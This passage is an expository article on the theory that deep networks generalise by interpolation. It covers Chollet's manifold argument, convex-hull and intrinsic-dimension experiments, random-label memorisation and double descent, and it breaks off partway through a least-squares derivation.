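# Interpolation in neural networks: the theory behind it, and what it implies for perception and reasoning

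## The argument that deep learning works by interpolation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. An automatic training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the known answers for a large set of examples. This method is called deep learning when the function has many layers. Image recognition, speech recognition and language models depend on it.

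It is less obvious why a function tuned on one set of examples should give good answers on others. A popular explanation is that networks interpolate, meaning they fill the gaps between their training examples. If that is all they do, they should recognise images and sounds well but do badly on reasoning problems unlike any in their training data. François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, has made this argument most clearly, first in a blog post and then in successive editions of a textbook.

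### How a network learns from examples

A typical network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, written as θ, and the whole network is a function f_θ. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes the output of a ReLU network as a surface of flat pieces joined at their edges, which training rearranges until the surface runs close to the data.

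Closeness needs a measure, the loss. For numerical predictions the usual choice is the average squared error over the n training examples,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct output. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L, which records how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and then shifts every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

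θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η sets the size of the step.

A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a network will do well on other examples. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* demonstrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. If the labels are shuffled so that they bear no relation to the images, even a fairly small network will still reduce its training loss, but its performance on other images will not improve at all, because there was nothing to learn. Practitioners therefore hold back some examples and measure the model's error on those, called the test error. A model overfits when it starts to pick up accidents of its training sample, so that its training error keeps falling while its test error rises.

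In *Fit without fear*, a survey of the mathematical theory, Belkin (2021) makes the standard assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, a low test error demonstrates in-distribution generalisation, meaning accuracy on new examples from that distribution. It does not guarantee extrapolation to inputs from a different distribution. Belkin grants that the assumption has significant limitations but uses it throughout because it gives the simplest setting in which to make progress.

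### Kernel regression

Kernel regression is a simpler method than a neural network, and it makes the role of the training examples visible. A kernel K(x, z) is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. The Laplace kernel, for instance, is e raised to minus the distance between them, so it equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs:

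f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

The weights come from one matrix calculation, α = K⁻¹y, where K here is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs and y is the list of training outputs. With these weights, f passes exactly through every training example.

Suppose there are just two examples: input 0 has output 0, and input 1 has output 1. With the Laplace kernel, the weights are about −0.43 and 1.16. At 0.5, halfway between the inputs, the formula gives 0.44, which seems reasonable. At 10 it gives roughly 0.0001, because 10 is far from both training inputs and so both terms in the sum are nearly zero. The rule "output equals input" would give 10. This matters for neural networks because, under certain conditions, very wide ones behave like kernel regression with a kernel of their own.

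### Chollet's argument in eight steps

Chollet published the first version of this argument in May 2017, in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras blog. The current edition of the textbook restates the argument in chapter 5, which explains why networks generalise, and in chapter 19, which explains what they cannot do.

1. Natural data lie on a manifold. An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 possible values each, which allows 256 to the power of 784 images, and hardly any of them look like digits. Those that do form a connected, smooth structure. A digit altered slightly is still the same digit, and a chain of digit-like images leads from any one to any other. A manifold is a structure of this sort, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it and locally flat, as a curve drawn on a page is. Chollet's "manifold hypothesis" extends the claim to all natural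 data, including faces, voices and language.

2. A trained network is a smooth curve fitted to samples from that manifold. Gradient descent requires a differentiable function, so the map from input to output has to be continuous. Chollet compares training to uncrumpling a ball of paper: each layer makes one simple movement, and together they flatten the manifold out. Partway through training, the fitted curve roughly follows the manifold itself.

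3. The network handles a new input by interpolating along this learned approximation of the manifold, that is, by relating the input to training examples that lie close to it there.

4. Interpolation needs close neighbours. The training data have to cover the manifold densely, above all near the boundaries between categories. Away from the data, the network's outputs stop making sense.

5. Perception meets these conditions. People and networks alike can classify a beetle by its similarity to beetles they have met before. Chollet calls this value-centric abstraction, and judges pattern recognition and intuition to be "largely interpolative in nature".

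6. Reasoning works differently. It depends on exact matches of structure, which Chollet calls program-centric abstraction: the rule for carrying a digit in addition is the same whichever digits are involved. A smooth map suits such rules badly. For most programs, in Chollet's view, either no network of practical size can compute them, or one exists and training cannot find it.

7. A trained network cannot make up the difference when someone uses it. Its parameters freeze at the end of training. From then on it can retrieve and reapply the patterns stored in them, but it cannot recombine those patterns into a new program for a new problem.

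8. A network trained and used in this way will therefore recognise well and fail at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. More data and more parameters will not change that, because the fault lies in curve fitting.

Strictly, gradient descent in step 2 requires the network's output to vary smoothly with its parameters, not with its input. In practice, standard layers make the output continuous in both, although a ReLU network is not smooth everywhere because it has kinks where its linear pieces meet.

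More importantly, the list contains two separate limits. In step 4, a network fails on inputs far from its training data, whatever the task. The limit in step 6 depends on the kind of task and would apply even close to the training data. Chollet's example of the second limit is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written out digit by digit. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, it reaches very high accuracy but still makes occasional mistakes, because it has interpolated between sums and never encoded the algorithm taught in primary school. Similarly, a network trained to sort lists of five numbers needs a great deal of data, still gets some wrong, and must be completely retrained for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length. Either limit could hold without the other, since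 a network might compute an exact rule but fail on unfamiliar kinds of input, or it might lose accuracy only gradually as inputs get farther from its training data but still make mistakes in long addition.

Step 6 is stronger in Chollet's 2017 post than in his textbook. The post put anything that requires reasoning out of reach of deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw at them", and gave the example of writing software from a product manager's description, which coding models have since made outdated. The textbook keeps much of this language but adds that the two kinds of abstraction form a spectrum, and that a model could to some extent reason by embedding discrete programs in a continuous manifold, much as a polynomial with enough coefficients will pass through any set of points. On this account, nearly every task mixes the two kinds. A mathematician looking for a proof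 relies on intuition about where it might lie, and recognising the objects in a scene takes some implicit reasoning about how they relate. With this caveat, step 6 is a claim about efficiency and reliability rather than mathematical impossibility: smooth curves are the wrong tool for exact rules, just as a hand-written program is the wrong tool for reading handwriting.

### Local and extreme generalisation

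Chollet's best-known example is a network trained to choose launch parameters that will land a rocket on the moon. The network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, enough to cover the range of possible inputs densely, before it could reliably map parameters to landing sites. Human engineers instead built a physical theory, derived a solution from it and needed one or a few attempts. The network would achieve local generalisation, while the engineers showed what Chollet calls extreme generalisation, the ability to cope with situations unlike any experienced before, using little or no new data.

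Both approaches could land the rocket accurately, but they differ in how much data they need and in what happens when the task changes. An engineer asked to aim for Mars can use the same equations, while on Chollet's account the network would need a new set of launches, because it has learned from a dense sample of one region and can't generalize outside it.

Chollet later made the terms more formal. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper in which Chollet also proposed a definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, sets out a scale:

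- Local generalisation, or robustness, is the capacity to cope with fresh examples when the task, or small group of tasks, is fixed in advance, the examples come from a familiar distribution and the training data sample that distribution densely. An image classifier that tells unseen cats from unseen dogs has it.
- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. The example is a domestic robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee.
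- Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's only examples in 2019 were biological.

The 2019 paper defines local generalisation slightly differently from the blog post. In the blog post, it breaks down when inputs "differ even slightly" from the training data, so it depends on distance. In the paper, it covers new points from a known distribution, which is close to what statisticians call in-distribution generalisation. Such points are usually near the training data, but not always. A photograph of a rare breed of dog may belong to the same distribution as the training photographs and still have no near neighbour among them, which is why the paper's definition also requires a dense sample.

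Chollet has kept the diagnosis but narrowed the class of systems it covers. In a February 2024 remark recorded on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet described large language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that work by "memorization and interpolation". That December, OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Chollet interpreted o3 as a search through possible programs, with the written steps serving as the program and the network guiding the search. The textbook now exempts such systems from step 7 and groups them under test-time adaptation, which covers any method that searches or continues learning while it works on a problem. The exemption is only partial, since Chollet still told Fast Company Middle East in March 2026 that current models hold more knowledge than a person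 does and have "very low ability" to recombine it when given something new.

### Three meanings of "interpolation"

The argument depends on the meaning of "interpolation", a word that researchers use in at least three ways. The oldest technical usage is probably the simplest. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) traces it to Andrey Kolmogorov and Norbert Wiener's work in the 1940s on signals that vary over time, where interpolating meant estimating a value between two observations and extrapolating meant predicting the future. Machine learning researchers adopted the words without settling what "between" should mean for an input with thousands of coordinates. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), Krueger and colleagues remarked with some surprise that they could find no existing definition in the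 field's literature, and supplied one.

In the first sense, exact fit, a model interpolates its data if it has zero error on the training examples (f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i), or nearly zero. Belkin uses the word this way for models that fit even noisy data exactly, and theorists use "interpolation regime" in the same sense. The statistician Cosma Shalizi equates interpolation with memorization in the title of an online notebook, *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), and distinguishes it there from drawing curves through points.

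The second is convex-hull interpolation. The convex hull of a set of points in the plane is the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a new input x lies in the hull of the training inputs if it is a weighted average of them, x = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, with nonnegative weights λᵢ that sum to one. A new photograph lies in the hull if some pixel-by-pixel blend of the training photographs reproduces it. Both Krueger et al. and Balestriero et al. use this definition.

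The third meaning, Chollet's, is manifold interpolation. A new input counts as interpolation if it lies between training inputs along the curved surface that the data occupy. The textbook distinguishes this from straight-line averaging by noting that the pixel average of two handwritten digits is usually not a digit. Manifold interpolation is the hardest of the three to check. Researchers can measure training error directly and compute whether a point lies in a hull, but nobody has an equation for the manifold of photographs.

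A toy case with a single underlying variable can distinguish the three. A pointer sweeps around a semicircular dial from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., at 15 degrees an hour. A model predicts the temperature at a given time from the two coordinates of the pointer's tip. The possible inputs form a one-dimensional manifold, the rim of the dial, inside a two-dimensional space. The training data are three temperature readings: 10 degrees at 6 a.m., 17 at 10 a.m. and 21 at 2 p.m. One model passes through all three readings. Another predicts their average, 16, at every time.

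Noon lies midway between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. along the rim, so a question about noon requires manifold interpolation. But because the rim curves outward, noon is outside the convex hull of the training inputs. On a dial of radius 1, the straight line joining the 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. positions passes 0.87 above the centre, while the tip of the pointer at noon is 1 above it. Further readings would not help, since every new position on a circular rim lies outside the hull of the others. The midpoint of the straight line is inside the hull, because it is the average of two training inputs, but it corresponds to no time of day.

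| Model and question | Exact fit | In the convex hull | Between neighbours on the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model through all three readings, asked about noon | yes | no | yes |
| Model that always answers 16, asked about noon | no | no | yes |
| Model through all three readings, asked about the midpoint of the line | yes | yes | no |
| Model through all three readings, asked about 6 p.m. | yes | no | no |

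The first column describes the model, and the other two describe only where the question lies, so a model with zero training error can still face a question that is extrapolation by both geometric standards, as in the last row. If the input had been the hour written as a number, the rim would have become a straight line and noon would have fallen inside the hull as well. Most people first meet interpolation on a graph with one input along its horizontal axis, and such a graph cannot show the difference between the two geometric meanings.

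Chollet means manifold interpolation, but the theory that people often cite in support concerns exact fit. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing the hull with the "interpolation regime", and exact fit differs at least as much from what Chollet means. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says that a network generalises because training passes through an intermediate stage at which the curve roughly follows the manifold. He treats exact fit as a failure, warning that a network trained for long enough ends up purely memorising its data and does not generalise at all. Belkin's survey is about models that reach zero training error and still predict well, including the pattern known as double descent, in which test error falls again as models grow past the size needed to fit everything. Belkin adds that exact fit is not necessary for good generalisation either, and that practitioners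 often stop training before they reach it. Step 3 needs separate evidence because it is a claim about where new inputs lie and how a network arrives at its answers for them, while theorems about exact fit cover only what happens to test error when training error reaches zero.

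## Whether new images lie between the training images

To test whether a new image lies in the convex hull of the training images, a computer searches for a weighted average of them that equals the new image. It either finds the weights or proves that none exist. The results are easier to understand with an equivalent test, in which a new point lies outside the hull exactly when it is farther out in some direction than every training point. On a line there are only two directions, so a new point is usually inside. An image with thousands of pixels has an enormous number of ways to be more extreme than every training image, and any one of them puts it outside the hull.

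### Convex hulls in many dimensions

Balestriero and colleagues begin with a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi published in 1988. Imagine N training points and one new point scattered uniformly at random through a ball in d dimensions. In their version of the theorem, as d grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull of the training points tends to 0 if N is less than

2^(d/2) / d

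and to 1 if N is greater. The threshold is about 51 points for d = 20, about 1,100 for d = 30 and about 10¹³ (ten trillion) for d = 100. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 dimensions.

The second half of that statement is too strong. The original theorem concerns whether any of the N points falls inside the hull of the others, and one point doing so does not mean that a typical new point would. In 30 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies beyond 97.7% of its radius. A new point at that distance can be inside the hull only if some training point lies at least as far out in the same direction. The region containing all such points makes up less than one part in 10²⁰ of the ball, so a sample of 1,100 has practically no chance of including one. The thresholds are best read as minimums, since a new point is almost certainly outside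 the hull when the sample is smaller than the threshold and may still be outside when the sample is far larger.

The experiments on real datasets matter more, because images do not fill a ball uniformly. Balestriero's team used MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They varied the number of dimensions by either cropping each image to a central patch or smoothing and shrinking the whole image. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of pixel values rose, and became negligible well before the images reached full size.

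Perhaps the test should not use raw pixels, since a network classifies images from features it computes internally. The team repeated the test with ResNet18, an 18-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, which represents each image as 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. For comparison, they used random projections, in which each coordinate is a random weighted sum of the pixels.

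| Share of test images inside the hull | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST, trained features | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR, trained features | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet, random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet, trained features | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding coordinates can move a point out of the hull but never into it, because weights that reproduce all 512 numbers also reproduce any 30 of them. So at most about 1% of ImageNet's test images can lie inside the hull in the full feature space. Training also did not reliably bring new images into the hull. It helped on MNIST, but at 30 dimensions far fewer CIFAR and ImageNet images lay inside the hull with trained features than with random projections.

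### Why a curved manifold does not help

Even if images vary in only a few ways, as in Chollet's manifold hypothesis, a modest training set may not surround new images. The temperature dial's data have only one dimension, yet every new position on the rim lies outside the hull of the others.

Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When the points lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, the number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull did not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space. Extra coordinates in which the points do not vary independently give a new point no additional way to fall outside the hull. The researchers then placed the points on a one-dimensional path that winds around a simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. The number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path wound through,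 because each bend into a new dimension adds a direction in which a new point can be the most extreme. Hull membership therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which can be very high even for a low-dimensional manifold if it bends through many dimensions.

This is a sound argument against describing image recognition as convex-hull interpolation. It does not affect Chollet's claim in *Deep Learning with Python*, which is about interpolation on the manifold.

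### Extrapolation of limited extent

How far new images lie outside the hull matters, because being only just outside might be a technicality. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that every CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull of the training set, by 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and 10% on average. The test images also lay outside the training set's hull in the 64-dimensional last hidden layer of a trained network.

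They then replaced each test image with the nearest point on the hull. A network that had classified more than 90% of the originals correctly got only 33% of the replacements right. The usual definition counts the boundary as part of the hull, so the replacements were interpolation and the originals were extrapolation, and the network was much more accurate on the extrapolation. The comparison is a little unfair, since the replacements look blurred and people would struggle with many of them too. Still, it shows that the distance to the hull matters, because moving an image there removes detail that the network needs.

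Yousefzadeh and Mollick conclude that image classification is extrapolation within a scope that the training data define. X-rays lie outside the hull of CIFAR-10, as new test images do, but nobody expects a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify them. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited" and connects it with the size of modern networks. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class. A few parameters may be enough to separate the training images correctly, but the classifier needs spare ones to change the boundaries outside the hull without changing those inside it. As Yousefzadeh acknowledges, spare parameters allow infinitely many such extensions, good and bad, so a large network can extrapolate well only if the training method favours a good one. The argument does not explain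 why it would.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "scope." Unlike the hull, it separates a new photograph of a truck from an X-ray, but it does so by subject matter. A geometric account would need a criterion that places the photograph inside and the X-ray outside.

### A hull inside the network

Yousefzadeh and Mollick considered the reply that test images might fall inside the hull in some other feature space. They called such a space imaginary because they had found no trace of it in the features of trained networks. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for it within the activity of a network's last hidden layer. That activity might lie on a curved surface of few dimensions, and the hull should then be measured along that surface.

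To find the surface, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The input was the activity of 128 artificial neurons in the last hidden layer of small networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The middle layer had 2, 4, 8 or 16 neurons. Bonnasse-Gahot then fed the reconstructed activity back into the original network and checked whether its accuracy dropped. Four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve accuracy, and in those dimensions nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The better networks needed fewer dimensions.

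So whether a network interpolates, in the convex-hull sense, depends on the coordinates used, just as it did when the position of the dial's pointer was replaced with the hour written as a number. The two sets of measurements are compatible because Balestriero's team used the network's features unchanged, while Bonnasse-Gahot straightened them first.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because with tens of thousands of training points in four dimensions, almost any new point from the same distribution would land inside the hull. It is more informative that so few dimensions preserve accuracy, though the task may be part of the reason. The last hidden layer of a ten-class classifier only has to keep ten groups apart, which does not take many dimensions, however complicated the images are. Networks that distinguish a thousand classes, or describe a scene in words, might need many more.

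At 16 dimensions, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them with the images outside it. Being inside the hull did not reliably predict whether a network would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor. Networks were more often correct on images close to a training image, whether those images were inside or outside the hull. The exception was the fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly and did not show this pattern on every measure of distance.

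### How many dimensions images have

Manifold interpolation presupposes a manifold, and a network can sample one densely only if it has few dimensions. Researchers call the number of independent ways in which data vary their intrinsic dimension. They usually estimate it from the distances between neighbouring examples. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours. In a solid, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many, and in d dimensions the factor is 2^d. A common estimator works backwards from this rule:

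d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σⱼ log( T_k(x) / T_j(x) ) ]⁻¹

Here T_j(x) is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. In high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this estimator with k between 3 and 20. They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values each. If those figures are right, natural images vary in a few dozen independent ways.

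There are good reasons to think these dimension estimates are too low. Pope and colleagues added noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, so the dataset must have had at least 256 dimensions, yet the estimates were between 20 and 28. They also made images of dogs with a generator that had a known number of free inputs. The estimates were about right for 10 inputs, but levelled off at 20 to 32 for both 64 and 128. The generator may not have used all its inputs, but these results still make it hard to rule out a much higher true dimension when an estimate is 30.

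Other estimators disagree, sometimes by a lot. For CIFAR-10, the four methods that Pope and colleagues compared gave intrinsic dimensions of 7, 11, 21 and 96. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave estimates between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. The survey's other test used 698 pictures of one sculpted face. This set should have three dimensions: two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting. The estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26.

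Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the underestimation grows drastically as the true dimension rises. They also prove that an ordinary network layer cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through it, because it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor. Yet in nearly all published measurements the estimated dimension rises through a network's early layers, so those estimates must be tracking something other than the true dimension. Bonnasse-Gahot's result does not depend on an estimator of this kind, but its claimed agreement with earlier measurements is now weaker evidence for it.

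Another kind of evidence gives more support to the manifold hypothesis. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell generated images of basenjis from those of beagles, and varied the number of free inputs to the image generator from 16 to 128. With more free inputs, the networks needed more examples to reach a given test error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels square, with the free inputs fixed, made almost no difference. Learning theory predicts this, because the number of samples needed to learn a boundary between two classes on a manifold grows exponentially with the dimension of the manifold and does not depend on the dimension of the space around it. The result fits Chollet's account of why perception is learnable, and does not depend on knowing the exact dimension of natural images.

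Chollet's stronger version of the hypothesis puts all the digits on one connected manifold, but the evidence is against this. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images lie on several separate manifolds, roughly one for each class. One can gradually turn any 2 into any other 2, but the path from a 2 to an 8 would probably pass through shapes that are neither.

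To test this, Brown and colleagues used a type of image generator that cannot produce separate clusters of images without also producing images that connect them. They compared one generator trained on a whole dataset with separate generators for each class, using the same total amount of computation. On MNIST the separate generators did better, scoring 13.5 against 19.1 on a measure of image quality where lower is better. Splitting the data into random groups made the score worse, at 23.7, so the gain did not come just from having several generators. CIFAR-100 was an exception, which they attributed to having too few images per class. Estimated dimension also varied between classes in five of the six datasets they examined.

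This evidence is indirect, and a few rare, ambiguous shapes connecting the classes would be hard to distinguish from a gap between them. The difference matters for interpolation because, if the classes are separate, a network can interpolate between two 2s, but there may be no data between a 2 and an 8.

There is good evidence that images occupy a very small, highly structured part of pixel space, and that this makes them easier to learn. It is less certain that the structure has only a few dozen dimensions, and it seems doubtful that even handwritten digits lie on a single connected manifold.

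### Which definition predicts accuracy

Whether a test point lies inside the convex hull of the training data does not predict a model's accuracy on images, and the same is true for models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers had commonly assumed that these atomic models are accurate because they interpolate. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) studied such models in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*. When they reduced their data to two dimensions, every test point lay inside the hull. People usually inspect such data in two-dimensional plots, which helps to explain the assumption. With 10 to 20 dimensions, almost no test points lay inside the hull, and the models needed those extra dimensions to reach their best accuracy.

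The models did tend to make smaller errors where training points were denser around the test point. The relationship varied with the material, the model and the way of encoding the atoms, but it agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding on digits and small photographs, despite the differences in data and method. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a later review of the field, still includes the hull as a way to flag unfamiliar inputs, but warns that in high dimensions it flags most inputs.

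Nobody has tested manifold interpolation itself in this way, because that would require knowing the manifold. Nearness and density are imperfect stand-ins for it. A point can be close to its neighbours without lying between them. For example, if readings stop at 6 p.m., then 6.01 p.m. is close to the last reading but not between any two. The correlation also does not prove that distance causes the errors, since a badly drawn digit is both unlike other digits and hard to read. Still, the best geometric predictor of accuracy so far is how close a new input lies to the training data, preferably measured in the features the model uses. That supports Chollet's claim that networks need close neighbours (step 4) more directly than the claim that they work by moving along a manifold (step 3).

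## Exact fitting and double descent

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a neural network can memorise. They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes, so a truck might be labelled "frog". They trained standard image networks on these images, with the same settings as for the true labels. The figures below come from runs without regularisation (techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large weights).

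| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

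The networks trained on random labels fitted their training data almost perfectly, but did no better on the test images than guessing, which would get 10% right. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random noise. When Zhang's team randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every one, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. A network can therefore fit many wrong labels and still learn from the right ones.

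The team also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any set of labels for n inputs of d dimensions. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of what the networks in the table had.

### Why the classical bounds failed

Statistical learning theory traditionally explains generalisation with bounds of the form

test error ≤ training error + capacity term

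where the capacity term grows with the variety of functions a model can represent. One common measure, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best available function at matching labels of +1 and −1 assigned by coin flips. Another, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points to which the model can give every possible combination of two labels. Both depend on the model and not on the true labels.

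On random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of 0 and a test error of 90%, so any valid capacity term for it must be at least 90 percentage points. The term doesn't depend on the labels, so it is just as large when the network is trained on the true ones. The bound then guarantees only that test error will be no higher than about 90%, when it was in fact 14%. The bound is true, but it doesn't explain why the network did well. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's output can change when one example is replaced, also don't depend on the labels, so they fail for the same reason.

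*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) instead infers the networks' capacity from their training error on random labels. If the networks could represent only a limited variety of functions, that error would have been high. It was not, so their good performance on real labels must depend on which of the many fitting functions training selects.

### Double descent

The traditional advice was to avoid fitting the training data exactly. A model that is too small misses real patterns, and one that is too large picks up chance patterns in the sample, so test error should follow a U-shaped curve as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) examined larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They found that test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly,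 and then falls a second time, a pattern they called double descent.

Their cleanest experiment used random Fourier features. The model converts an image into N numbers by applying N randomly chosen wave functions to its pixels. The waves stay fixed and training sets only their coefficients, so this is a form of linear regression. With 10,000 MNIST digits as training data, test error fell as N increased, then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more than 10,000 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. They chose the minimum-norm solution, the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. As N increased further, test error fell below its earlier minimum and kept falling. Kernel regression, the limit of infinitely many features, had the lowest test error.

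They then trained a two-layer network, adjusting all its weights, on 4,000 digits. This time the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden neurons. The threshold was the number of examples times the number of classes because the network has ten outputs to match for every digit, and each parameter can satisfy about one such requirement. (The Fourier model has a separate set of N coefficients for each class, so there the classes cancel out.)

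Belkin's team used ten points on a graph to illustrate why a larger model can do better than a smaller one that already fits perfectly. They fitted a curve through all ten with 40 random ReLU features, and another with 4,000. The norm of the coefficients, rescaled to allow for the number of features, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the second curve looked smoother. A larger set of features offers more exact fits to choose from, so the smallest norm among them is lower. If the true pattern is smooth, the smoother curve will usually be nearer to it.

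### Deep networks, training time and label noise

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in both deep image networks and transformers trained to translate. It was strongest when some training labels were wrong. When ResNet18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 without added label noise, their test error levelled off around the threshold, and adding noise produced a peak there. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error peaked even without added noise. Nakkiran's team suspects that label noise is only a stand-in for anything that makes the data hard for the model to represent.

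Whether such a network reaches exact fit can depend on how long it trains, so its parameter count alone cannot locate the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it achieves close to zero training error. They expect the peak to occur when that number is close to the number of training examples actually used.

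This definition predicts that test error can also peak during training, because longer training raises the effective complexity. Wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise improved, got worse and then improved again. Medium-sized networks that could barely reach an exact fit got worse and did not recover. The definition also predicts that extra training data can raise test error, because a model that easily fitted the smaller dataset may only just be able to fit the larger one. Some of the translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

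Some evidence suggests that smoothness matters in these networks too. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) tracked the Jacobian norm, which measures how sharply a network's output changes when its input changes slightly. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the norm rose and fell with test error over training. This correlation fits Belkin's explanation but does not show that smoothness causes the second descent.

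### Where the peak comes from

In linear regression the peak can be derived. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, assume n examples generated by

y = xᵀβ + ε

where x is a list of p features, β is the list of true coefficients and ε is noise with variance s². In the simplest case the features are isotropic, meaning here that they are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so that no direction is special. Let g = p/n be the number of parameters per example, and let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients. The error to work out is the average squared gap between the model's prediction for a new x and the noise-free answer xᵀβ.

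A single training example shows the mechanism. With one feature, an exact fit requires a coefficient of y/x, which equals β + ε/x. If x is 0.1, the noise ε is multiplied by ten. With 100 features, the minimum-norm solution is xy/‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x, and the noise contributes a vector of length |ε|/‖x‖. Since 100 features of variance 1 give x a length of about 10, the noise is divided by about ten. But the solution captures β only along the direction of x and is zero along the other 99 directions.

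For n examples, stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X. Below the threshold, least squares gives

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

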